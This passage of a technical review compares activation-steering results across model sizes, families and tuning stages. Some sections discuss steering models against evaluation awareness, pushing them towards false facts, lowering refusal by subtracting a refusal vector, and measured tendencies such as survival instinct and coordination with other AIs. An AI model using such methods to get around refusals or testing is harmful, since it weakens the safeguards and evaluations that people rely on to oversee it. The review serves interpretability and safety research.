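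The smaller search may not explain the whole drop. It included a depth of 0.8, which was best in every Qwen3 model up to 14B, so it mainly left out the weakest and strongest injections, at relative strengths of 0.25 and 4. If steering the largest models works best at one of those strengths, the table understates its effect on them; otherwise, some of the decline could be real. Running the full search on the larger models would show which is true.

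Wu and colleagues also stored the weights of most of the larger models with fewer bits to save memory. In Qwen3 32B, the effect was 4.9 at one precision and 4.3 at the other, so this change probably didn't cause a large drop there. They didn't run this comparison on the 70B and 72B models.

### Whether the model family matters more than size

The effect can differ more between models of similar size than between models of very different sizes. Among the models in the table with 8 or 9 billion parameters, it ranges from 7.0 in Mistral's model to 21.0 in Gemma 2. Among those with 24 to 32 billion, it ranges from 4.9 to 22.9. A study that compares a small model from one family with a large one from another could therefore find that the effect either grows or shrinks with size.

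*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors, task vectors and a method called DoLa on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It didn't test CAA, so its results are better evidence about differences between models than about the strength of CAA.

A function vector comes from the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples, much like the vectors Shih and colleagues used. Researchers add it to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt without examples. A task vector also comes from a prompt with examples, but it replaces the residual stream instead of adding to it. DoLa compares token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen, to make answers more factual without adding a vector.

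Da Silva and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on 11 tasks, including finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They compared each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when the prompt contained five worked examples. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which accuracy under steering exceeded each fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
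|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

All three rows use the best layer for each combination. Tuning the function vectors also meant trying 2 to 1,024 attention heads and multiplying the vector by 0.5 to 64. This raised the share of combinations above 90% from 20% to 52%, which means that many models that seemed hard to steer just needed different settings. Even after tuning, about a quarter of the combinations recovered less than half of the accuracy that worked examples gave.

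Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, while results in smaller models varied more. This counts against the idea that every form of steering weakens as models grow. But function vectors worked especially poorly in Gemma 2 27B, even though it responded most strongly to steering among the larger models Wu and colleagues tested. The same model can therefore seem easy or hard to steer depending on the method and task.

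DoLa's effect showed no simple relationship with model size either. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.32 in the original Llama 7B but brought no improvement in Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B. It didn't raise accuracy in any of the three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, but it also failed in most of the smaller models, so size doesn't explain the failures well.

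Da Silva and colleagues found no pattern in the models' design that explained the failures. They checked features including the number of layers and attention heads, the length of the activation vectors and the size of the vocabulary. Model families also differ in their training data and methods, which the researchers couldn't vary separately, so the effect of family may reflect several unmeasured differences at once.

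Across the models in these studies, family often makes a larger difference than size, though size may still matter within a family. The families don't come in matching sizes, so neither study can cleanly separate the effects of family and size.

### What a fair comparison of sizes must hold fixed

The models should share their training data and recipe, as the Pythia models do, and should either all be base models or all be instruction-tuned in the same way. The experimenter should make a separate vector for each model from the same examples, and test several extraction positions in every model, because a single position may favour one model.

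Comparisons across model sizes must also use the same concepts, because changing the mix could easily create a false effect of size. In Qwen3 8B, Wu and colleagues found an average effect of 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract ideas, a larger difference than their fitted slope would produce between 0.6B and 14B. Billa found that the same concepts tend to steer well in different models. The readability of concepts in a 1.5B Qwen model predicted their steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B with a rank correlation of 0.85.

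Researchers comparing models of different sizes should choose the layer and coefficient separately for each model, but use the same search procedure for all of them. They should try the same relative depths and range of relative strengths, choose among them by the same rule, and run the final test on separate concepts. If they steer at several layers, they also need a rule for the number of injections, because steering every layer means more injections in a deeper model.

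As Wu and colleagues note, steering models at equal relative strength still doesn't guarantee an equal effect on their computation. Comparing the strongest effect each model can reach within the same limit on output damage would depend less on assuming that it does. The score should be a logit difference or a log-probability contrast, reported with each model's unsteered value.

The comparison also needs more model sizes than the fitted curve has free parameters, and ideally several training runs at each size. Otherwise, a quirk of one model can look like a trend, as the gap between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B shows.

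None of these studies meets all the conditions. Billa used a well-matched model family but didn't search over steering strength, while Wu and colleagues searched over strength in a family whose models came from separate training runs. Applying their search to Pythia would combine the two advantages, but the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, so the experiment couldn't show whether the smaller effects in the 70B and 72B models come from their size.

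## Output damage and recovery from steering in larger models

A model can respond to steering and still have no usable range of coefficients, because its text can break down at a lower coefficient than the one needed to change its behaviour. Both coefficients may rise as models grow, so the range could widen or narrow, depending on which rises more.

Damage usually starts slowly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their simplified model, prediction error grows with the square of the coefficient near zero, so halving a small coefficient cuts the damage to a quarter. They saw the same curve near zero in real models of many sizes. When the behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the coefficient, there can therefore be a usable range of coefficients, though it may be small. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steering towards some concepts went from too weak to incoherent within a narrow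 band of coefficients.

The range also depends on how much damage the experimenter accepts. Raj picked the strongest setting that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy, then tested it on new questions. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit when it was 1 percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was 3 points. A range measured on a few questions may therefore not hold on others. Raj's models are all about the same size, so these results don't show whether the range changes as models grow.

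### Damage in Llama 3 8B and 70B

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that larger models withstand steering better. It compares Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3 70B Instruct, using CAA vectors for personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking. In a layer sweep with coefficients of −1 and 1, steering worked best at layer 15 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 29 of 80 in the 70B model. Hao, Panda and colleagues also varied the coefficient from −10 to 10.

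| Measure | Coefficient | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range that increased matching answers | −10 to 10 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
| Coherence on new kinds of question | −10 to 10 | Fell much faster | Fell more slowly |
| Change in MMLU score, vector from 89 examples | 2 | +3.7% | −8.4% |
| Change in MMLU score, vector from 1 example | 2 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| Perplexity | 1 | Worse on almost all topics | Not measured |

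The first row covers questions like those used to make the vectors. The largest effect was about the same in both models. Hao and colleagues describe the 70B curve as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B curve and suggest that larger models learn more robust representations.

For the second row, they wrote 540 questions of the kind users might ask and had Llama 3 70B Instruct score the replies for behaviour and coherence. The judge was also one of the two models tested, so it may have given higher scores to text that resembled its own unsteered output. More importantly, steering had no clear effect on behaviour in either model. The 70B model stayed coherent at higher coefficients, but the results didn't show a usable range for either model on these questions.

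On MMLU, by contrast, the 70B model lost more accuracy than the 8B model at a coefficient of 2, even though that value is at the edge of the 8B model's range and only a third of the way through the 70B model's. Hao and colleagues used MMLU's small set of development questions, so the 8B model's slight gain may be noise. The 70B model's loss is less likely to be noise, because its score fell by at least 7.4% however many examples went into the vector.

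Measures of damage often disagree. In Qwen2.5 7B, *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that an instruction-following test missed the early loss of coherence and that perplexity tracked it only partly. Perplexity can even improve as the text gets worse. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), a tenfold increase in steering strength lowered the perplexity of text from the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B from 60.5 to 19.6, because the model was repeating words, which made the text easy to predict. Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how probable the unsteered model's answers remained under steering, but only in the 8B model.

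Tolerance to steering also varies between model families. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B stopped producing usable text at large positive coefficients, while the smaller Phi-3.5 Mini remained usable over a wider range. Comparing two Llama models isn't enough to tell whether size or some other difference between models matters more.

### Steering Gemma 3 towards false answers

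A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, reports that the usable range for steering is narrower in larger Gemma 3 models. Its author tested whether steering could produce false answers to factual questions. The motivation was evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers sometimes steer against it so that a model behaves as it would in real use, and the author saw this as making the model believe something false.

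The author had Claude, Anthropic's model, run the experiment. The first question was what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each steering strength, Claude counted the answers containing "owl" and measured how much the steered model's score fell on five simple Python tasks. The usable range ran from the strength that produced the wrong answer to the strength that damaged the code.

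Steering made the smaller models give the wrong answer fairly easily. The larger ones became incoherent first, so no range of steering strengths gave a coherent wrong answer. Two more questions, one with a vector for Sydney over Canberra and one with a vector for Venus over Mercury, were tested only on the three smallest models. The range again narrowed with size, although the planet question was easier to steer than the other two.

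This test is very small. If each Python task is scored pass or fail, one failure moves the damage score by 20 percentage points. The first vector contrasts two wrong answers, so it isn't designed to push the model away from "falcon". Each vector also comes from a single pair of words, which makes it noisy.

Noise in the steering vector could matter more in larger models. In Hao and colleagues' MMLU test, a vector made from one example reduced the 70B model's accuracy by twice as much as the 8B model's, in percentage terms. Averaging over 89 examples removed most of the 70B model's loss and all of the 8B model's. The narrowing in Gemma 3 might therefore be smaller with better vectors, though nobody has repeated the Gemma 3 test with them.

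The author's explanation is that larger models recall facts through stronger mechanisms, spread over more layers and with more redundancy, which makes them harder to override with a single vector. On this view, a vague inference such as "this is probably a test" could be easier to change than a well-known fact. *What Can We Actually Steer?* offers some indirect support, although its comparison doesn't involve model size. Steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse for imitating public figures, which depends on knowledge.

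Commenters objected mainly to the method. One argued that simply adding a steering vector may push a larger model's activations away from their normal values, and that better vectors could avoid this. Another recommended steering more layers and asking more varied questions. A third suggested that Google's safety training might have made its open models harder to steer, which the author thought unlikely. The author agreed that better methods deserved a test, but replied that anyone relying on steering would then have to keep improving it as models grow.

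One commenter pointed to their own method, AntiPaSTO, which learns an intervention on the model's weights instead of adding a fixed activation vector. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) reports that with default settings the method worked best in small models, but after a search for better settings it scored 43.9 in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 38.7 in the 270M model. This shows that larger Gemma 3 models still respond to interventions, but it doesn't show that a simple vector would be enough.

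### Whether the two findings conflict

The same vector could have less effect on a larger model, for example because the model's residual stream has a larger norm, and this could explain both results. The table illustrates this with invented thresholds.

| Model | Behaviour changes at | Text breaks down at | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 2 | 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Larger model, same vector has a third of the effect | 6 | 18 | 6 to 18 |
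| Larger model, behaviour is also harder to change | 20 | 18 | None |

In the second row, both thresholds triple, so steering needs larger coefficients. The ratio between the thresholds stays at 3, so a usable range remains. Hao and colleagues saw this horizontal stretch on A/B questions. They didn't report relative strength, so the stretch may reflect only the coefficient's units. Units can't fully explain their results, though, because a vector that moved the 70B model less should also have done less harm to its MMLU score.

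A stretch alone can't produce the Gemma 3 result either, because it never moves the point of breakdown below the point where the behaviour changes. The result requires something like the third row, where the strength needed to change the target behaviour grows faster than the strength needed to damage the text. Strong factual recall could cause this for a well-known fact but not for an opinion. The two findings are therefore compatible, but a weaker push in larger models only partly explains the first and can't by itself explain the second.

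Larger Gemma 3 models can have a wide usable range for other targets. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the series, while it chose which of two tasks to carry out. They trained a probe to predict the model's preferences and used the probe's direction as the steering vector, adding it to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other.

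Changing the relative strength from −0.06 to 0.06 raised the probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.01 to 0.99. At 0.10, about 90% of replies were still coherent. Gilg and colleagues chose the 0.06 limit after seeing the results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the exact cut-off. The steering involved shifting a choice between two available options, which may be much easier than replacing a fact.

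The same method barely worked in Qwen 3.5 122B. At a relative strength of 0.05, the difference between positive and negative steering was at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The difference never exceeded 0.17 even at strengths up to 2, so low strength can't explain the failure. But Gilg and colleagues tested only ten pairs of tasks, and this model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. They note that such models may respond less to single-vector steering whatever their size.

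### Models that return to the task

A steered model sometimes goes off topic, interrupts itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and starts again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and 27B).

The researchers asked models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered every generated token with a sparse autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic. A judge model split each reply into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt. For each feature, the researchers looked for the steering strength at which the first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average. A recovery counted as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

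In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and gave a better explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still included an irrelevant law of optics. Across 4,877 replies, the model restarted in 7.4% and did so successfully in 3.8%. The other four models restarted in at most 1.2% of replies and succeeded in less than 1%.

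| Condition | Replies with a restart | Successful restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steered with vectors from Wikipedia topics | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Steered, 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steered, 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steered, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| All models, unsteered | 0% | 0% |

The 7,892 unsteered replies show that the questions themselves don't cause restarts. Results with the Wikipedia vectors show that recovery doesn't depend on sparse autoencoder features. Four other judge models also found the most restarts in Llama 3.3 70B.

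In another control, McKenzie and colleagues tested whether off-topic text alone can cause a restart by having the unsteered model continue the opening of a steered reply. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. With steering on, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions, and about 50% of those succeeded. Selection explains part of the gap in restart rates, because long off-topic openings can come only from replies that hadn't recovered early. But the control shows that off-topic text can trigger a restart without the model detecting the steering vector.

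It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering on throughout, continuations averaged 8.7 without an on-topic opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, and 54.5 after the model had corrected itself. Having relevant text to continue from therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal mechanisms, or the model's own correction may be more helpful text to continue from.

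McKenzie and colleagues looked for such mechanisms by comparing replies paired with the right question to replies paired with the wrong one. They picked out 26 features whose activity differed between the two, then set them to zero during steering. This cut the share of replies with several attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while zeroing random features of similar activity didn't reduce it.

The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. They don't simply detect off-topic text, since about half were no more active on such text. On 20 new questions, removing all 26 lowered successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three replies in 240.

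### Why the restart rate doesn't predict failure at larger sizes

The 3.8% comes from one large model, and the other results don't form a trend. Gemma 2 27B stayed below 1% despite being more than three times the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.3 70B also differs from the 8B model in its training, and McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of size, design and training.

After training on written examples of self-correction, Llama 3.1 8B restarted more often, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed the same. A larger model could therefore restart more often just because its training made phrases like "let me try again" more common.

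McKenzie and colleagues also steered the 70B model earlier than the others, at a relative depth of 0.41 rather than 0.48 to 0.62. They chose the earlier layer partly because recovery was easier to see there, and they suggest that it gives the model more computation with which to correct the change. This choice could explain some of the gap between models.

The rate also does not measure how hard a model is to steer. The calibration aimed for equally poor first attempts in every model, so steering had already pulled all five off topic. The relative strength each model needed would be a better indication of how size affects the difficulty of steering. Even in the 70B model, more than 96% of steered replies had no successful restart.

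The figure could also be too low, because the judge counted only recoveries that the model announced. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge for silent recoveries but dropped it after it gave much higher scores than a human did. They deliberately used concrete, unrelated topics, which make a lapse easy to see. A reply steered towards honesty or caution may contain nothing that looks like a mistake, and they didn't test whether models recover from that kind of steering.

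## Whether instruction tuning makes a model easier to steer

Steering usually gives better results in instruction-tuned models than in their base models. But much of the difference comes from the vectors and the tests, so it doesn't prove that a tuned model responds more strongly to the same vector. A base model can score worse because its activations don't yield a good vector, because it responds weakly even to a good one, or because the test requires it to follow instructions.

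Suppose an experimenter makes a steering vector from prompts that tell the model to be honest or dishonest, then tests it on questions that the model must answer with "yes" or "no". A base model that doesn't follow the honesty prompts yields a vector that captures little about honesty, and one that doesn't follow the answer format may give no answer to score. Adding the instruction-tuned model's vector to the base model helps to separate these problems. If the base model then does well on the same test, a good vector can steer it, and the problem was the vector made from its own activations.

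### Vectors made from written instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) ran this test with function vectors in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* Researchers usually make these vectors from prompts with worked examples, but Davidson and colleagues also made them from written instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals".

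The researchers used about 50 simple tasks. For each task, they averaged each attention head's output over prompts that contained an instruction and that the model answered correctly. They then inserted each head's average into prompts with uninformative text in place of the instruction, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The vector for a task was the sum of the averages for the 20 heads that raised this probability most across tasks. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the model raised accuracy on questions with no instruction from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

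To find out which part of training matters, one study compared four released versions of OLMo 2 7B: the base model and the versions that followed supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies), preference training (training on pairs of better and worse replies) and reinforcement learning. Vectors made from instructions worked better after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model, and better again after preference training. Reinforcement learning made little further difference. Vectors made from worked examples were already effective in the base model, so the improvement depends on how the experimenter makes the vector.

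In that comparison, each version received its own vector, so Davidson and colleagues also added vectors from the final tuned models to the base models. In three base models, including OLMo 2 7B, this raised accuracy nearly to the level of the steered tuned model. These base models could therefore pass the test without instruction tuning when given a better vector, and their own vectors were the main reason for their lower accuracy earlier.

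The Llama 3.2 base models were an exception. Vectors from their tuned versions had little effect on them or did slight harm, and it is unclear why.

The choice of layer could have put base models at a disadvantage. In the Llama base models, the heads that mattered only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than those that mattered only for examples, while in the tuned models the two groups were at almost the same depth. Injecting a third of the way through the network may therefore suit the tuned models better, and it worked especially badly in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. But when Davidson and colleagues used the best layer for each model, accuracy rose and the overall pattern stayed the same.

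*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) also used the best layer and coefficient when it compared base and tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on 12 tasks. Accuracy under steering was higher in the tuned versions, by an average of 0.21 in Llama, 0.09 in Gemma and 0.07 in Mistral. However, accuracy under steering was strongly correlated with accuracy before steering (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). A tuned model that is more accurate before steering can remain more accurate afterward even if steering improves both versions equally.

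Differences between model families can be much larger than these gains. On the task of naming a word's category, the Llama base model reached an accuracy of 0.085 under steering, while the Gemma base model reached 0.902.

Tuning also changes some vectors more than others. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and Cai, 2025) found that the truthfulness direction was very similar in base and tuned models, but the refusal direction differed. Results for simple tasks may therefore not apply to refusal.

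### Honesty steering at each stage of OLMo 3

*AntiPaSTO* compares more training stages, but with a method that changes the model's weights. The method starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into input directions V, output directions U and a strength S for each pair. It then learns a change that depends on the coefficient:

W'(α) = U (S + αΔS) R(α) Vᵀ + W_rest

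Here ΔS changes the strengths, R(α) rotates the input directions, and W_rest is the part of the matrix that the method does not change. If x is the input to the matrix, steering changes its output by (W'(α) − W)x, so the size and direction of the change depend on x. CAA adds the same αv for every input. AntiPaSTO also makes its changes in layers from about 10% to 90% of the way through the model.

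The training data consisted of 800 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it is honest and the other that it is dishonest. The test used 1,360 moral dilemmas with yes/no answers, some of which involve honesty, and 40 control questions that honesty steering shouldn't affect, such as the choice of a favourite colour. The score is based on how many answers flip between coefficients of −1 and 1:

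net = max(0, intended flips − wrong flips)

P = net / (net + control flips)

R = net / (number of honesty questions)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose steering flips 12% of the honesty answers in the intended direction, 2% in the wrong direction and 20% of the control answers. At these rates, net is 0.10, P is 0.33, R is 0.10, and F1 is 0.15, or 15 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. The published score also gives more weight to answers the model was confident about and penalises weak shifts in probability.

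After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 7B splits into two branches. The developers trained the Instruct branch for conversation, with explicit safety data, and the Think branch mainly on written reasoning with answers that can be checked.

| OLMo 3 7B version | Score | Intended flips | Wrong flips | Control flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 1.8 | 5.3% | 0.5% | 24.1% |
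| Instruct, preference training | 0.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Instruct, final | 0.3 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 20.6% |
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 4.2 | 9.6% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Think, preference training | 1.2 | 3.6% | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| Think, final | 6.4 | 14.5% | 0.8% | 22.5% |

The base model may still be steerable despite its score of 0. The paper suggests that the model may not have followed instructions, which would affect both the training prompts and the test. The score also counts only answers that change from "yes" to "no" or the reverse, so steering that lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.60 would not raise it.

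The paper's explanation for the difference between the two branches is that safety training adds filters near the output that block steering, while reasoning training keeps the model's internal structure flexible. But preference training cut the score by about 70% in both branches, so the decline isn't specific to the branch with more safety training. The branches diverge most in the last stage, when the Think model's score rises from 1.2 to 6.4. Even then, steering changed a larger share of the control answers than of the honesty answers, so the final Think model may just change its answers more readily.

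All of these scores are low. A plain instruction to be honest or dishonest scored 10.8 in the Instruct branch after supervised fine-tuning, which is higher than any steered OLMo 3 score. Scores in the paper's repeated runs typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 7, and the paper reports no measure of spread for the OLMo 3 results. A difference of 1.5 points between stages could easily be due to chance, and so could the Think model's higher final score.

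The results may not apply to CAA either. The paper tested ordinary activation addition in other models, though not in OLMo 3, and which models were easier to steer depended on the method. Gemma 3 1B scored higher than Qwen3 4B with AntiPaSTO (31.2 against 9.3) but lower with an added vector (0.0 against 6.1).

### Steering the choice of tool

A comparison based on tool calling uses an added vector and covers a wide range of model sizes. A model calls a tool, such as a weather service, by writing the tool's name and the inputs it needs. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models from one tool to another. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who steered towards concepts.)

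For each of 15 tools, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token over a few requests that called for that tool. The steering vector was the difference between two tools' averages. They added it at the last layer to the last token of a new request, with a coefficient of 0.7. The prompt had already started the answer in the right format, so the model only had to write a tool's name.

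The table gives the percentage of tool pairs in which steering produced the intended name, with the tuned model first and the base model second.

| Model | 15 tools, start of name | 15 tools, full name | Airline tools, start of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 27 / 27 | 7 / 7 | 10 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 54 / 27 | 31 / not reported | 77 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 83 / 48 | 56 / 27 | 94 / 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 / 66 | 60 / 43 | 80 / 80 |
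| Gemma 3 12B | 100 / 55 | 73 / not reported | 90 / 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 / 84 | 78 / 62 | 77 / 97 |

Four of the 15 names begin with "get", so a model that always wrote one of those four would score 27% in the first column. Steering therefore had no visible effect in either 270M model or in the 1B base model. From 1B to 12B, the tuned Gemma models did much better than the base models. The gap was smaller at 27B, where the base model did better on the airline tools. The airline result is less reliable, because that test used only 30 pairs for most models and included requests that were also used to compute the vectors.

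The base models' lower accuracy on the task doesn't explain the gap. Without steering, the 4B base model picked the right tool for 10 of the 15 requests, and the tuned model did so for 14. When Wu, Wang and colleagues counted only the requests that each model had handled correctly, steering produced the full intended name in 26% of pairs in the base model and 58% in the tuned one.

A larger coefficient closes only part of the gap between base and tuned models. In a separate test with 20 pairs, the 4B base model's success rate peaked at 80% with a coefficient of 1 and fell to 65% at 3. The tuned model reached 100% at 1 and stayed there. In a third test, with five tools, raising the coefficient from 0.7 to 1 increased the 27B base model's successes from 48 to 58 out of 60, while the tuned model's rose from 59 to 60.

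Because the steering vector is added at the last layer, the gap between base and tuned models must come mostly from the vectors, the final matrix and the logits before steering. Vectors from tuned models aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly as those from base models with the direction that raises the target name's logit. Instruction tuning seems to have produced better vectors here, perhaps because a tuned model has already prepared the tool's name by the last layer. Wu, Wang and colleagues didn't compare steering in base and tuned models at middle layers, where the two could respond differently to steering.

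They also tested whether unsteered models could write the correct call on a standard set of function-calling questions. Three Gemma base models and the Llama one did so only 2% to 10% of the time, yet comparing their activations with the average for each tool identified the right tool 61% to 82% of the time. Starting the answer in the right format didn't help the two Gemma base models tested this way, but it raised the Qwen3 4B base model's accuracy from 58% to 80%. So a test like this is suitable for only some base models, even when the answer is started in the right format.

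The information that can be read from the activations may mainly reflect the request's topic and have little to do with choosing a tool. A separate text encoder that saw only the request identified the right tool 81% of the time.

### Why refusal is easier to lower than to raise

Instruction tuning could also make a behaviour easier to steer in one direction than in the other. Ali and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal vector had a larger effect than adding it in all three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They suggest that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards replies that people prefer. If this training has already pushed refusal close to its maximum, steering can reduce refusal more than it can increase it. They didn't test this explanation on base models.

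A simpler explanation, which doesn't require safety training to play a special role, is a ceiling effect. In the original CAA experiment on the 13B model, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.56, 0.78 and 0.86 at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability by 0.22, while adding the vector raised it by only 0.08. But because the probability started at 0.78 and can't exceed 1, no vector could have raised it by more than 0.22.

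A vector with equal effects in both directions can produce the whole asymmetry, even though some seems to remain when the averages are converted to logits. The conversion gives a fall of about 1.0 and a rise of about 0.5, but it is unreliable when questions start with different logit differences. Suppose 89% of the questions have a logit difference of 1.96 before steering, and the rest favour the other answer so strongly that steering hardly changes its probability. The average is then 0.78 without steering, 0.56 when every logit difference falls by 1.41, and 0.86 when every one rises by 1.41, the same as the measured averages.

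Equal shifts in log-odds are plausible, because *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that the log-odds of answers matching a persona changed linearly with the steering coefficient.

The other CAA behaviours allow a better test. If the ceiling matters, any behaviour that starts high should be easier to lower, whether or not safety training encourages it. The table uses Panickssery and colleagues' results for both models. A negative rise means adding the vector lowered the probability.

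| Behaviour | 7B start | 7B fall | 7B rise | 13B start | 13B fall | 13B rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Hallucination | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Immediate reward | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sycophancy | 0.69 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0.63 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Corrigibility | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
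| Survival instinct | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

In both models, every behaviour was easier to lower if it started above 0.6 and easier to raise if it started below 0.6. Developers don't train chat models to hallucinate, yet hallucination started at 0.81 in the 7B model and was much easier to lower. In the 13B model, it started at 0.54 and was easier to raise.

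A system prompt can change how steering affects the same model. Without one, the 13B model's preference for immediate reward started at 0.49, and steering lowered it by 0.05 or raised it by 0.17. A prompt telling the model to care only about short-term reward raised the starting value to 0.81, and steering then lowered it by 0.33 or raised it by 0.13. For corrigibility, steering also went from having a larger effect upward to having a larger effect downward when a prompt raised the starting value from 0.57 to 0.79. The weights were the same in each comparison, so a difference in training can't explain these reversals.

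Safety training may still be the reason that refusal starts so high in Llama 2 Chat. If so, Ali and colleagues would be right that training causes the asymmetry, and the ceiling would explain how. A stronger version of their idea is that training makes the model itself respond more to steering against a trained behaviour. *AntiPaSTO* offers some indirect evidence against this. Steering against learned behaviours often damaged the text sooner, but across 500 runs, only 8% of questions were consistently easier to steer in one direction from one training run to another. However, the Qwen3 models were consistently easier to steer towards dishonesty.

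Testing the stronger claim for refusal would require steering the base and chat models of Llama 2 in both directions and measuring the logit difference on each question. If only the ceiling matters, adding and subtracting the vector should change the logit difference by similar amounts in both models. If training has a separate effect, subtracting the vector should change the logit difference more in the chat model, even on questions that start near 0.5.

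## Moving vectors between base and instruction-tuned models, and between sizes

Making a steering vector can take hundreds of example pairs and a layer sweep, so it would save work if a vector made in one model (the donor) also steered others (the recipients). Researchers can copy a vector unchanged between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but they have to convert it before moving it between models of different sizes.

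### Why a copied vector can work

A steering vector has one number for each coordinate of the residual stream, so it can only be added to a model with the same number of coordinates. Even then, it may not work. If someone shuffled the coordinates of a model's residual stream and reordered all its weights to match, the model would write the same text, but the old steering vector would change the wrong coordinates. Models trained separately, each from random weights, have the same problem, because nothing in training ties a particular coordinate to a particular meaning.

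Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the coordinates can keep roughly the same meaning if those weights change little. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in Llama 3. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of 20,000 token vectors in each model, then correlated these similarities across models. The correlation between a base model and its instruction-tuned version was always close to 1. Tuning can still change particular directions, as Du and colleagues found for refusal.

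### From base to chat in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues compared CAA vectors from the Llama 2 7B base and chat models at each layer. The cosine similarity between the two models' vectors generally fell with depth, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. They took the peak to mean that chat training had changed the representations in those layers less than in others.

The base model's vectors also steered the chat model, especially when added between layers 10 and 15. This may be because the two models' vectors are most alike at those layers, or just because the chat model is easiest to steer there. The chat model's own vectors also work best around layer 13, which fits the second explanation. Dividing the effect of the base model's vector by the effect of the chat model's own vector at each layer would separate the two explanations.

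Layers 7 to 9 are within the similarity peak, but transfer worked best at other layers. In the chat model, activations for matching and opposite answers separate clearly only from about layer 10. Vectors from layers 7 to 9 may therefore resemble each other without containing much of the behaviour.

### From instruction-tuned to base in Gemma 2

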